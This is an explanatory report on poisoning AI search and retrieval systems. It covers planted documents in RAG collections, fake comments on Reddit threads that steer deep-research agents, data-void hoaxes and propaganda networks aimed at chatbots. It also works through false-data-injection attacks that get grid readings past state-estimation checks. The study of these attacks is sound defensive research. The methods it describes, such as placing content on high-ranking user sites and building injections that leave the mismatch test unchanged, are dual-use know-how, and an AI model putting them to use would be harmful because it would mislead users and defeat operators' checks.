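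Once a document is in the context, its content can matter more than its rank. On Natural Questions, a PoisonedRAG document ranked first for 90 percent of questions and a ToxicRAG document for 47 percent, yet ToxicRAG succeeded about twice as often or more with every model.

The retrieval part of this test was very easy, however. For Natural Questions, Lu and colleagues indexed only 115 to 127 of the 2.7 million genuine passages and added 100 false documents, so nearly half of what the retriever searched was false. In their largest main test, with 9,139 genuine passages from the MS-MARCO web collection, a ToxicRAG document reached the model for only 66 percent of questions, and the attack's success rate was 61 to 63 percent, so retrieval seems to have limited the attack. A separate test used up to 100,000 passages from HotpotQA, about a fiftieth of the full collection.

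An attacker may also want to stop the system from giving a useful answer. In *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (April 2026), Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues planted one document per question that made the evidence look disputed. It ranked among the top five retrieved passages for at least 94 percent of questions. Depending on the model and question set, about 80 to 98 percent of answers became fluent and polite but too vague to be useful. Retrieving more passages didn't help. When the number retrieved rose from 4 to 10, the success rate against one model, Mistral-7B, rose from 86 to 92 percent. The models tested were mostly small and older, and the attack relied on their tendency to hedge when sources conflict. For a crisis monitor, a vague answer could be as harmful as a false alarm and harder to notice, since a duty officer would probably attribute it to thin reporting.

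The survey by Xu and colleagues, which covers work released up to the end of April 2026, classifies these attacks by where they enter (the stored content, the retrieval step, the context, or the extraction of private data), whether they damage integrity, availability or confidentiality, and whether they target questions known in advance. PoisonedRAG alters stored content to damage integrity on known questions. Attacks that cause vague answers damage availability. The false port report belongs with attacks on unknown questions, because the intruder doesn't know how the monitor words its query. The survey groups unknown questions with unknown private records as open-ended targets, which appear in 31 of the 64 attack papers but only 2 of the 56 defense papers and 1 of the 15 evaluation papers. A defense that does well in published tests may therefore never have faced an attack like the port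 report. Xu and colleagues also warn against ranking attacks by their headline success rates, since the studies differ in targets, access and measures.

### Three levels of access

All the attacks described so far assume that the attacker can write to the collection the system searches. For a company's private collection, this may require an insider, a stolen login or a shared folder that accepts outside documents. Access to a private collection is the hardest kind to get, but also the most useful, because the search ranks the planted document only against the company's own files.

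Anyone can publish a page on the open web, but a search engine must then index it and rank it above pages whose owners also want the top places. A new page from an unknown site starts far behind those competitors. Businesses spend more than $80 billion a year trying to rank well, according to a Wall Street Journal figure cited in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026).

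Posting on a site that already ranks well avoids much of this difficulty. A comment on a popular Reddit thread comes up in searches because the thread does. Luo and Chen (2026), in *One Polluted Page Is Enough*, collected the top ten Chinese-language results for 225 product searches. In 52 percent of the searches, the first and most valuable result was a page of user-generated content, such as a forum or self-publishing site, where outsiders could post. At ranks four to ten the share was 19 percent.

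| | Private collection | New page on the open web | Post on a site that already ranks well |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker needs | Permission to add documents, or someone else's login | A website | An account, often free |
| What decides whether the system retrieves it | Similarity to the question | The search engine's ranking | The host page's existing ranking, and which part of the page the system reads |
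| Main obstacle | Getting in | Competing pages | Moderators and the rest of the page |

*Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes* (2026) defines the "content-injection barrier" as how hard it is to publish with a given publisher's authority, and sorts the sources that AI search engines cite into low, medium, high and primary. For questions about a political party, the primary sources are the party's own sites. *Exposing Citation Vulnerabilities in Generative Engines* (Mochizuki, Komatsu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of political questions in Japan and the United States, found that AI search engines often cited low-barrier sources but tended to reflect their content poorly. A citation to an open forum is therefore a sign that the search engine is exposed to manipulation, but only weak evidence that the forum shaped the answer.

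The effect of a page's rank is less clear. Luo and Chen replaced a real brand with an invented one in a single retrieved page. When that page came first, the two most vulnerable models recommended the invented brand in 27 percent of cases, but in any lower position the rate was 1 to 4 percent. In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026), Chen, Ren and colleagues planted three pages that supported the same false recommendation and found no significant difference between the top, middle and bottom of the results. They tested rank on one model, Gemini 3 Flash. The number of planted pages may explain the disagreement, since three pages that agree can stand out anywhere in a list of ten.

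### Poisoned comments and deep-research agents

Deep-research agents break a question into many web searches and write a long report with citations. Running so many searches might protect them if an attacker can't predict the queries and one bad page gets lost among dozens. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov tested this in a study first released in May 2026. They ran 176 questions in 11 groups through three open-source agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, all using Google results and GPT-4o-mini. The groups covered subjects such as canceling a cable subscription, choosing antivirus software and finding Mexican food. The researchers chose subjects on which people value advice from other users, so the questions don't represent web searches in general.

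The searches kept returning the same pages. User-generated content made up 17 to 23 percent of the pages that the agents retrieved, and more than half of it came from Reddit. Zhang and colleagues measured the recurrence of a page u across a group of questions Q as

ρ(u; Q) = (number of questions in Q for which the agent retrieved u) / |Q|.

For one group of product comparisons, OmniThink retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions. In at least 10 of the 11 groups, each agent retrieved at least one user-generated page for more than one question. An attacker who alters such a page can therefore reach users without guessing exactly how they will word their questions.

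The researchers used software to intercept the search results on the way to the agent. Whenever a chosen page came up, the software added to its snippet about 13 words promoting an invented product, service or business. The researchers posted nothing online, and the agent saw no false text if the search engine didn't return the page. In a harder version, the software added about 130 words to the end of complete Reddit threads, where the false text made up at most 4 percent of what the agent retrieved.

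| | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One page altered, snippets only** | | | |
| Exposure | 60.6% | 76.2% | 57.4% |
| Reports that named the invented item, all runs | 30.7% | 37.1% | 21.7% |
| Reports that named it, exposed runs only | 50.6% | 48.6% | 37.8% |
| **Three pages altered, snippets only** | | | |
| Exposure | 66.1% | 87.5% | 78.7% |
| Reports that named the invented item, all runs | 40.9% | 45.8% | 32.8% |
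| **Three pages altered, full threads** | | | |
| Exposure | 35.7% | 75.6% | 61.7% |
| Reports that named the invented item, all runs | 18.8% | 30.7% | 18.3% |

The overall rate is the exposure rate multiplied by the rate among exposed runs. For Co-STORM with one altered page, this is 0.606 × 0.506 = 0.307. The study's abstract gives 38 to 51 percent as the share of reports affected by one altered page, but that range covers only exposed runs. Across all runs, the share was 22 to 37 percent.

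The agents' designs explain some of the differences. Co-STORM put every returned snippet into its store of notes, so it cited the altered page in every exposed run. OmniThink was the least affected. It split pages into chunks and kept only the three most similar to each section of its report, which amounts to a second round of retrieval. Results also varied by subject. Among exposed runs, the invented name appeared in 45 to 100 percent of reports on alternatives to a roadside-assistance club but in 0 to 30 percent of reports on cryptocurrency investments. For weight-loss supplements, no agent retrieved the altered page.

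After a draft of the study became public, moderators of Reddit communities about medical supplements reported that people were already posting material meant to sway AI answers, and the moderators changed how they moderated. Zhang and colleagues then tested Co-STORM on 460 questions adapted from posts in such communities. Exposure fell to 21.5 percent, and 46 reports, or 10 percent, recommended a compound that doesn't exist. This is probably the more realistic of the two figures, because the questions were more varied and came from real posts. It is also worrying, because many of the substances lack approval from the US Food and Drug Administration.

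The researchers couldn't attack commercial agents without putting false text on the live web, so they only counted how often those agents cited user-generated pages. Such pages made up 12.1 percent of the 5,157 citations from Gemini Deep Research but only 0.4 percent (3 of 748) of those from OpenAI Deep Research. Attackers therefore have more opportunity to reach Gemini's agent, though nobody has shown that the attack works on it. OpenAI's agent may retrieve user-generated pages without citing them.

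Blocking eight user-generated sites keeps text planted on them from reaching the model, but it also cut the average number of pages that Co-STORM found per question from 12.5 to 10.2. Zhang and colleagues conclude that blocking degrades the reports, though their automated quality score fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. They argue that the score is insensitive to the loss of first-hand experience, which is plausible for restaurant advice but untested. Screening for odd-sounding text would tend to remove genuine comments instead, because the planted text was more fluent than the comments around it.

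### From the laboratory to live search

These success rates all come from experiments that set exposure to the false document at 100 percent. *The Synthetic Web* forces its false article into first place. Chen, Ren and colleagues assume that the attacker's page appears in the results, and they caution that their numbers don't predict attack rates on the live web. Luo and Chen alter pages that a search engine had already returned. These are sensible ways to study how a model treats false evidence, but on the live web the hard part for an attacker is getting that evidence to the model.

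A rough estimate for a live attack multiplies three probabilities:

P(success) = P(the item stays up and gets indexed) × P(exposure, once indexed) × P(wanted output, once exposed).

Laboratory studies mostly measure the last of these, which varies greatly between models. With placement guaranteed, the attacks by Chen, Ren and colleagues succeeded in 31.4 percent of cases against Gemini 3 Flash and in none against Claude Sonnet 4.6. The study of deep-research agents also measured the second probability, so it is the best available guide to live search, but it did not measure the first. If moderators removed half of the planted comments before a search engine indexed them, Co-STORM's 31 percent would fall to about 15.

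Two other choices in that study probably made exposure look higher than an outsider could achieve. The researchers picked the pages to alter from the agents' own search logs, whereas a real attacker would have to guess them from ordinary searches. The snippet test also assumed that the added words would appear in the snippet, but a search engine chooses which lines of a long thread to show and may leave out a new comment at the bottom. On the other hand, the researchers placed the text at the end of full threads, a handicap that a real attacker could reduce by getting the comment voted up.

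Live attacks sometimes work. Luo and Chen recount that in March 2026, China Central Television's consumer-rights program exposed a trade in fake online reviews that could put an invented brand among the top recommendations of mainstream Chinese AI assistants within hours. The false claim about a hot-dog championship worked in less than a day. Few other pages cover an invented brand or an imaginary contest, and in such data voids a false page has little competition for a high rank. A false claim about a well-covered subject, such as a large company's earnings, would face far more competition. But even a low success rate can do harm on a popular subject. If 10,000 people asked about a supplement, a 10 percent success rate would give 1,000 of them the false recommendation.

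Laboratory rates may carry over best to systems that don't search the open web. The relief agency's monitor copies everything from several hundred chosen feeds, so a false report on any one of them enters the collection automatically, without having to rank in a search engine. It then competes only with what the other feeds published in the past hour, which at dawn may be a few dozen items. That pool is closer to the small index in the ToxicRAG test than to Google's, although the attacker still has to get into one of the feeds.

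## Why AI systems accept false data

A false report that reaches the model's context does no harm unless the model accepts it. Much of the work on protecting AI agents at this step concerns indirect prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in the content an agent reads. Schlichtkrull (2025) argued in *Attacks by Content* that attackers don't need hidden instructions. An agent acts on what it reads, so a false claim can lead it to take the same action an instruction would.

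### Lies that contain no instructions

Schlichtkrull compares two versions of a web page that sells airline tickets for £100. One contains an instruction for the AI agent to ignore competitors even if they are cheaper. The other contains a promise to refund 90 percent of the price after three days. Schlichtkrull argues that a filter that looks for instructions could catch the first version but not the second, which reads like an ordinary offer whether or not the refund is real. Schlichtkrull did not test such a filter.

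Schlichtkrull tested how often models pass false content on. He drafted 60 scenarios with the help of Claude Opus 4 and edited them by hand. Each gave a model a user's task and one misleading document from a web search, and asked whether to include the document in a summary for the user. The 19 models passed on between 61.7 percent (Claude Sonnet 4) and 98.3 percent (three models) of the documents. Results depended heavily on the subject. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected all ten healthcare documents but passed on all ten about charities. Schlichtkrull thinks charity fraud is especially dangerous because people give most right after a disaster, before well-sourced evidence is online. Every document was an attack, so the figures don't show whether the more resistant models were better at telling true from false or just more cautious.

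He proposes that agents work like professional fact-checkers. An agent would choose which claims to check, search for other evidence, look into who is making the claims, decide whether to accept them, and explain its decisions to the user. To test part of this, he gave the models a sentence refuting the document, a critical note on its source, or both. With both, they passed on between 0 and 31.7 percent of the documents. The note on the source worked better than the refutation for all 19 models. GPT-4.1's rate fell from 90 percent to 45 percent with the refutation alone and to 25 percent with the note alone.

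However, Schlichtkrull wrote the refutations and notes himself, so his test shows that models use a correct refutation they are given, but not whether they can find one. He reports that the best fact-checking systems judge only 60 to 65 percent of real-world claims correctly. Attackers can also poison the evidence that these systems search. *Fact2Fiction* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on fact-checkers that split a claim into parts and check each one. The attack's success rates were 8.9 to 21.2 percent higher than PoisonedRAG's. The false port report would be hard to stop even with a reliable fact-checker. It comes from a genuine news site, so a note on the source would be favorable, and ten minutes after publication nobody has written a refutation.

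### When a document overrides what the model learned

Sometimes a false document contradicts something the model learned in training, which researchers call a knowledge conflict. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes two other kinds of conflict. Retrieved documents can contradict one another, and a model's own knowledge can be inconsistent, so that its answer changes with the wording of the question.

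A model's own knowledge protects it against false data less than one might expect. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, asked five models 450 questions on subjects such as who directed a film, and put one sentence stating a false answer before each question. In a second test, the models saw the false sentence only after they had given their own answer. In a third, which used 100 of the questions, the models were told to use their own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors. The table shows how often each model gave the false answer.

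| Model | False sentence before the question | False sentence after the model's own answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 50.6% |

Gaps in the models' knowledge explain some of this, since they answered only 40 to 62 percent of the questions correctly without any document, but they can't explain all of it. In the first test, GPT-5.5 gave the false answer to 98.7 percent of the questions about the best-known subjects, yet it almost always rejected the false answer when told to use its own knowledge. The models seem to base their answers on supplied text unless told otherwise. Knowing a fact well did help once a model had committed to an answer. In the second test, GPT-5.5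 switched to the false answer on 94.6 percent of the most obscure subjects and 71.0 percent of the best-known ones.

Plausibility also affects whether a model accepts false data. *Task Matters* (2025) found that, on tasks that call for learned knowledge, models relied on that knowledge more when the contradicting text was less plausible. Some of the sentences that Llama rejected in Jeripity Venkata's test were absurd, including one that named an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE as the father of the US politician Rand Paul.

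Jeripity Venkata suggests telling models to check unverified sources against their own knowledge, though nobody has tested this instruction against real attackers. Following it would defeat the purpose of retrieval for current affairs. In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) collected facts that had changed after the models' training, such as which club a footballer plays for. GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, answered 23.3 percent of the open questions about these facts correctly without search and 91.8 percent with it. A model that distrusted every document contradicting its training would get most of these questions wrong.

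Walters and colleagues also found that models kept outdated answers even when the correct page was available. In August 2026, Luna confirmed that Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal, five months after Enrique Lores had replaced him. It had run one search and opened none of the 18 results. Much of this happens because the models don't read the pages. Gemma-4-31b endorsed 14 of 50 outdated sports claims when it had to find the correct page itself, and none when the researchers put the same page in its prompt. In its normal web search, Luna answered from the snippets without opening a page in 53.6 percent of cases.

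### What makes a model favor one source

Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) tested how models choose between documents that disagree. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, they gave models pairs of real web paragraphs with opposite answers to contentious questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. Relevance to the question had the most effect on a paragraph's win rate, the share of pairings in which the model's answer matched it. Adding a line that said what question the text was about raised the win rate substantially, while scientific references made little difference or lowered it. Statistics and quotations can still affect whether a model retrieves a page, since *MillStone* (2025) cites a finding that they raise a page's rank in AI search.

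Those models date from 2023, and Wan and colleagues left out web addresses and publication dates, so the models had little information about who had published each paragraph. But relevant text still misleads newer systems, even when it is true. In *Lazy Grounding*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) added documents that correctly answered a slightly different question from the one the user had asked. Search agents' accuracy fell by 5.9 points on average and by as much as 17.3. Fact-checking those documents would not have helped, because their claims were correct.

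Models respond to a publisher's identity when they can see it. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, showed 13 open-weight models two tables that disagreed about one detail of an invented person, place or product. Each table carried the name of an invented source, and nothing in either table showed which was right. Overall, the models tended to favor government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social media accounts. They also tended to favor newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. When Schuster and colleagues removed the source names and let the models reply that the question couldn't be answered, eight of the 13 gave that reply a probability below 10 percent.

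All 13 models reversed this ranking when two social media accounts each supplied a copy of the same table, favoring it over the government's. That could be sensible if the accounts were independent. But the models also switched when both copies came from the same account. The probability of the answer shifted by about 30 percentage points, compared with 34 when the copies came from two accounts. When the table appeared only once, with both accounts named above it, the shift was only 6 points and the models still favored the government's table. The models were therefore reacting mostly to repeated text and hardly at all to the number of sources. Sites that copied the false port report could make it more convincing to the model in the same way.

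In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether false documents sway deep-research agents. They wrote documents supporting a false conclusion for each of 100 research tasks, and counted a report as swayed only if it endorsed that conclusion as its own. Across two open-source agents, each running on three models, 54.7 percent of reports did so with one false document, compared with none without any.

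| What the researchers varied | Reports that endorsed the false conclusion, on average |
|---|---|
| Authority of the institution named as the source | High 61.0%, medium 57.7%, low 46.2% |
| Style of the document | Research paper 61.0%, blog 53.0%, news article 44.0%, social media post 37.5% |
| Position in the search results | Front 66.2%, spread out 65.5%, back 64.5% |
| When the agent received it | Before the research 40.5%, during it 44.2%, just before the final report 85.5% |
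| Number of false documents | One 54.7%, three 61.0%, five 58.3% |

Extra false documents made little difference here, although repetition had a large effect in the work of Schuster and colleagues. One possible reason is that their models always had a contradicting table in context, whereas an agent researching an invented finding may find nothing that contradicts it. The timing of the false document had the largest effect, probably because an agent that receives it early can still find evidence against it.

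Google's Gemini Deep Research adopted the false conclusion in 54 percent of reports when the documents named a high-authority source and in 8 percent when they named a low-authority one. Zhu and colleagues gave the system the documents directly, which may have made them look like material the user had chosen. A strong preference for high-authority sources would protect an agent from anonymous posts but make a false document on a respected site, such as the filing about Avon, more dangerous.

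Before the experiment, Zhu and colleagues used five models with web search, including the three that later ran the agents, to check each document. They kept only the documents that all five models judged misleading. A model can therefore recognize a falsehood when asked to check it and still adopt it while doing another task.

### Events after the knowledge cutoff

That kind of check works when the web already contains the truth, but it may not contain it minutes after an event. What the model learned before its knowledge cutoff is only general background. The monitor's model may have learned that the port has a grain terminal and that grain dust can explode, but neither fact shows whether an explosion happened this morning.

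Accepting the report can be reasonable. If the local site correctly reports a closure on 10 mornings in 10,000 and mistakenly reports one on 1 other morning, its closure reports are true 10 times out of 11, or about 91 percent of the time. A monitor that ignored them would miss nearly every real closure. But the 91 percent is based on a record in which the only false report was an honest mistake, so it doesn't apply on a morning when an intruder controls the site's account.

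General knowledge helps AI systems judge claims about some new events more than others. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-4o-mini judged 800 false claims about eight events after its cutoff and gave its basis for each judgment. For the 2024 World Economic Forum, it had no reliable basis for 17 percent of the claims, because conspiracy theories about the Forum were common before the cutoff. For the Paris Olympics, the Baltimore bridge collapse and two other subjects, the share was 55 to 63 percent. A false but sober report of a port accident would probably also be harder to judge, because it matches no familiar conspiracy theory.

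*Fact-checking AI-generated news reports* (2025) found a similar pattern with GPT-4o and GLM. Both models were good at rejecting false stories about famous people, such as one in which Kobe Bryant rejoined the Lakers, but often could not judge recent events, even with retrieval. Models cannot rely on suspicion in place of evidence. *One Fabrication Is Enough* (2026) found that models flagged 92 to 100 percent of invented news articles as fabricated, but also 20 to 68 percent of genuine passages.

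A model may not look for contradicting evidence even when it is one search away. *The Synthetic Web* (Shah and Ozgur, 2026) tested models on an artificial web of invented events, so no model could know the answers from training. The true facts appeared in several articles and the false claim usually in one. Placing the false article first in the search results cut GPT-5's accuracy from 65.1 to 18.2 percent. GPT-5 made about as many searches and page visits as before (6.6 per question, up from 6.5) and remained confident in its answers. A small group of people using the same search tool scored 93 percent with the false article and 98 percent without it, so the questions were answerable. GPT-5 dates from 2025, and newer models may do better, as Claude Sonnet 4.6's resistance to planted recommendations suggests.

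### The same weakness in power-grid readings

Numerical systems can accept false data for a similar reason, even if they contain no language model. The operators of a power grid can't measure everything directly, so they use software to estimate the grid's condition from many meter readings. This is called state estimation. In its simplest form, the readings follow

z = Hx + e,

where z is the list of readings, x is the unknown state of the grid, e is the measurement error, and H is a matrix, set by the layout of the grid and the properties of its lines, that gives the readings each state should produce. The software finds the estimate x̂ that best fits the readings, then calculates the readings that x̂ implies, Hx̂. If the total mismatch, ‖z − Hx̂‖, exceeds a threshold τ, the software concludes that some readings are bad.

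Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed how an attacker can get past this check. Let a be the list of amounts that the attacker adds to the readings. If a = Hc for some list of numbers c, the false readings are exactly what the meters would show if the state had changed by c. The estimate therefore moves to x̂ + c, and the mismatch becomes

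(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂.

The false readings produce the same mismatch as the true ones, so they pass the check whenever the true ones would. The attacker can therefore make the error c as large as they like.

For example, two equally accurate meters might measure the flow on one power line. Each reading should equal the flow, so H is a column of two ones, and the best estimate is the average of the readings. In this example, τ = 1.

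| Readings | Estimate | Mismatch at each meter | Total mismatch | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 (true) | 10 | 0 and 0 | 0 | Passes |
| 13 and 10 (one altered) | 11.5 | 1.5 and −1.5 | 2.12 | Flagged |
| 13 and 13 (both altered) | 13 | 0 and 0 | 0 | Passes |

Raising both readings by 3 is a change of the form Hc, with c = 3, but raising only one is not, because two accurate meters measuring the same flow cannot show 13 and 10.

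Adding a third, accurate meter lets the software detect a problem, but the software may then discard the accurate reading. With readings of 13, 13 and 10, the estimate is 12 and the total mismatch is 2.45, so the software raises a flag. A traditional next step is to remove the reading that fits worst. Here that is the accurate 10, which is 2 away from the estimate, while the false readings are each 1 away. The two false readings that remain agree perfectly. Engineers knew that bad readings which agree with one another could cause this problem, and they developed better ways to decide which readings to remove. Those methods still used the same mismatch test to detect errors, so a change of the form Hc never triggered them.

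The attack is hard to carry out. In a longer version of the paper, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) explain that an attacker needs to know the grid's current layout, which changes often and is normally available only in guarded control centers. The attacker must also alter the right meters, many of which are in protected substations. However, in simulations of a standard test grid with 1,122 meters, altering 10 was usually enough to put a chosen error into one chosen quantity. The simulations used a simplified, linear model of power flow, and experienced operators might notice oddities the software missed. Later researchers have tried to relax these conditions. *Targeted False Data Injection Attacks Against AC State Estimation Without Network Parameters* (2021) deals with attackers who lack the grid's parameters and with the more realistic alternating-current model.

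The grid software and the port monitor's model can only check whether the data they receive are consistent with each other. A false report or reading that agrees with all the other data passes, however well the check works, because a true one could look exactly the same. To detect the falsehood, the system must receive data the attacker hasn't altered, such as readings from a protected meter or the harbor log, and give them enough weight.

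False news is easier to get past an AI system than false meter readings because it conflicts with less of the other data the system reads. An attacker who falsifies grid readings must change several meters by matching amounts to stay consistent with the physics of the grid. But an invented explosion would conflict with very little that the monitor reads at dawn. The harbor log did conflict with it, but the model never received the log.

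## Fake news sites and the answers of chatbots

The port monitor accepted a false report of an explosion because nothing else it read contradicted it. Chatbots that search the web have the same problem in a data void, where few pages cover a subject. Hoaxers have shown that one page in such a void can change a public chatbot's answers. It is less clear whether a government can do this on a large scale. Two studies from early 2025 tested chatbots on Russian falsehoods. The chatbots repeated the falsehoods in 33 percent of answers in one study and 5 percent in the other.

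### How a data void forms

Golebiewski and boyd described data voids in 2019 as a weakness of search engines. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues apply the idea to chatbots, which have the same weakness when they rely on a search engine. If no reputable page covers a question, the model uses whatever the search returns.

A void can exist around a single question even when the wider subject is heavily covered. Reporters have written vast numbers of articles about Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, but hardly any about whether he spent 14.2 million euros of military aid on a retreat that Hitler used to visit. Newspapers seldom report that something did not happen, so a sufficiently odd invented story is the only coverage of its claim until a fact-checker notices it.

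This also limits what a propagandist can gain by publishing more copies. Suppose a search returns ten pages. If only ten pages on the web address the question and all of them are false, a thousand more copies add nothing. If 5,000 reputable pages address it, a thousand false copies make up a sixth of the total. They would take fewer than two of the ten places on average even if the search engine picked pages at random, and real search engines tend to favor established sites.

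According to Alyukov and colleagues, users encounter disinformation this way only when they ask a very specific question, the topic has little good coverage and the chatbot's safeguards fail. They think this is unlikely in ordinary use, but it is easy to arrange on purpose.

### A hot-dog champion and a dead president

Thomas Germain, the BBC reporter behind the hot-dog championship, picked a contest that nobody else had written about. He also published a page on traffic officers who excel at hula-hooping. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, the interviewer searched Google for that subject during the recording. Google's AI Overview, the summary above its search results, named two of the officers he had invented.

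Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider published a page that ranked her first in a later contest, supposedly held in Paris, but the chatbot still named Germain as champion. Germain's best guess is that his own BBC article strengthened his claim by repeating it, even though the article explained that the claim was false. If he is right, both the hoax and the article exposing it helped fill a gap in the information available to the chatbot. However, a single failed hoax is weak evidence for this explanation.

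Companies use the same method to sell things. Germain got the idea from a search specialist, Lily Ray, who told him it was already widespread. He also recalled a study in which about 44 percent of ChatGPT's answers to searches for the best product of some kind cited a blog post in which a company had ranked itself first. He found such promotional material behind answers on health and personal finance, where a wrong answer does more harm than one about competitive eating.

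The second hoax claimed that President Trump and Vice President JD Vance had died of rabies. In June 2026, DuckDuckGo's Search Assist, which writes AI summaries for the company's search engine, repeated the claim to users. It cited a false article on a site called WKNA49 and an unrelated ABC News report, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026). The story came from r/poisonai, a Reddit group whose members post absurd falsehoods in the hope that AI systems will repeat them. Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies* put the group's membership at 45,000 about half a year after it started.

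The hoaxers made little effort to be plausible. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* reproduced one post that said Vance was born in 2001 and died at 205. Every genuine report on Trump's activities after his supposed death on June 7 contradicted the story, but those reports were unlikely to mention rabies, so a search for the rumor would probably have missed them. The ABC link made the answer look better supported, but it did not support the claim.

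Search Assist repeated a claim from a source, so it is misleading to call the error a hallucination, as Tom's Guide did. The word usually means something a model makes up. Tom's Guide named Reddit as the source and described WKNA49 as an official news channel, while the incident database lists WKNA49 as the cited site. DuckDuckGo said someone had "deliberately tricked" Search Assist. The company fixed the result and planned further updates.

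Both hoaxes prove that the attack can work on public systems, but not how often it does, because people whose attempts fail rarely publish the result.

### Partisan sites that pose as local newspapers

Local politics is full of data voids because few reporters cover most local races. American journalists use "pink slime" to mean partisan sites that pose as independent local papers. In late September 2026, about five weeks before the US midterm elections, SEJ's *‘Pink Slime’ Is Infecting AI Chatbots Ahead of the Midterms* (2026) highlighted reporting that such sites were shaping chatbots' answers about key races. Two news researchers made a similar charge in Politico Magazine, writing that voters were "unknowingly being served partisan talking points in the guise of neutral news summaries" (quoted in Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?*, 2026).

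A pink-slime site deceives readers about who is speaking, as the invented Iranian columnists did, so every sentence on it may be accurate. To show that such a site had shaped a chatbot's answer, a researcher would have to compare the chatbot's answers with and without the site in its search results.

Other sites of this kind publish invented stories. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, reports that John Mark Dougan belonged to a network of 167 sites that posed as local newspapers. Dougan is an American who fled to Moscow while under investigation for hacking and extortion. NewsGuard first audited chatbots in 2024 and found that ten leading models repeated the stories of a related Russian operation 31.75 percent of the time. According to Lawfare, the chatbots mistook fronts such as the "Boston Times" and the "Flagstaff Post" for local papers.

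Chatbots also give wrong answers about elections when no adversary is involved. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reported on a study by Forum AI that asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. Nearly 36 percent of the answers about elections contained a factual error, and 90 percent failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. More than half of the election answers therefore seem to have failed on bias or sources alone. Because errors are this common, an error in an election answer is weak evidence of poisoning.

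### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages. It may not be intended to influence chatbots, but if it is, it is the best-studied attempt to do so. It is separate from the website Pravda.ru. NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) describes how the network operates. It started in April 2022, soon after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign interference online, identified it in February 2024 and found that TigerWeb, a company in Russian-occupied Crimea, ran it.

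The sites publish only material copied from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers, under names such as NATO.news-pravda.com. About 70 of the sites target European countries, and some publish in less widely spoken languages such as Irish. The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, estimated that the network published 20,273 articles every 48 hours, or roughly 3.6 million a year. NewsGuard counted 207 provably false claims in the articles.

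Hardly anyone reads these articles. One of the English-language sites averaged 955 visitors a month, and the network's 67 Telegram channels averaged 43 followers each. The American Sunlight Project concluded that the articles were probably meant for AI models, a tactic it named "LLM grooming". In January 2025 Dougan told a conference in Moscow that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI."

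Dougan's boast is suggestive, but he is known for his own fake sites, and it doesn't establish what TigerWeb intended. Alyukov and colleagues point out that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence, partly to justify their budgets. Three million articles could impress a funder even if no person or machine read them.

Some of the Pravda network's material has spread to more authoritative sites. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025), an investigation with the Finnish company CheckFirst, found links to the network in Wikipedia articles and in Community Notes, the corrections that users of X attach to posts. A chatbot that blocked all 150 domains could still pick up a Pravda claim from a Wikipedia article that relied on one of them, or from the source the network had copied. In *Talking points*, Maristany de las Casas (2025) investigated chatbots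 that surfaced Russian state media, which a block on Pravda domains would not cover.

### Why the measured rates differ

NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on the network's claims for its March 2025 report. Alyukov and colleagues ran a test on April 22, 2025, partly to check that report, and published the results in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review. In July 2026, NewsGuard worked with NPR on a test of newer claims from Russia, China and Iran, which NPR described in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026).

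| | NewsGuard, March 2025 | Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | NPR, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 15 false claims, three prompts each | 13 questions | 15 false claims, two questions each |
| Wording | Neutral, leading and malicious | Neutral, with a request for a yes or no and a list of sources | Neutral and leading |
| Chatbots | 10 | 4, each tested four times in two countries | 6 |
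| Answers | 450 | 416 | 180 |
| What counted against the chatbot | Repeating the claim, even with a caution | Confirming the claim | Anything less than a full debunking |
| Main result | 34% repeated the claim, 48% debunked it, 18% gave no real answer | 5% confirmed the claim | About 75% debunked the claim |
| Use of suspect sources | 12% of answers linked to Pravda | 8% of answers linked to Pravda | Chatbots cited state-aligned sites about as often as search engines listed them |

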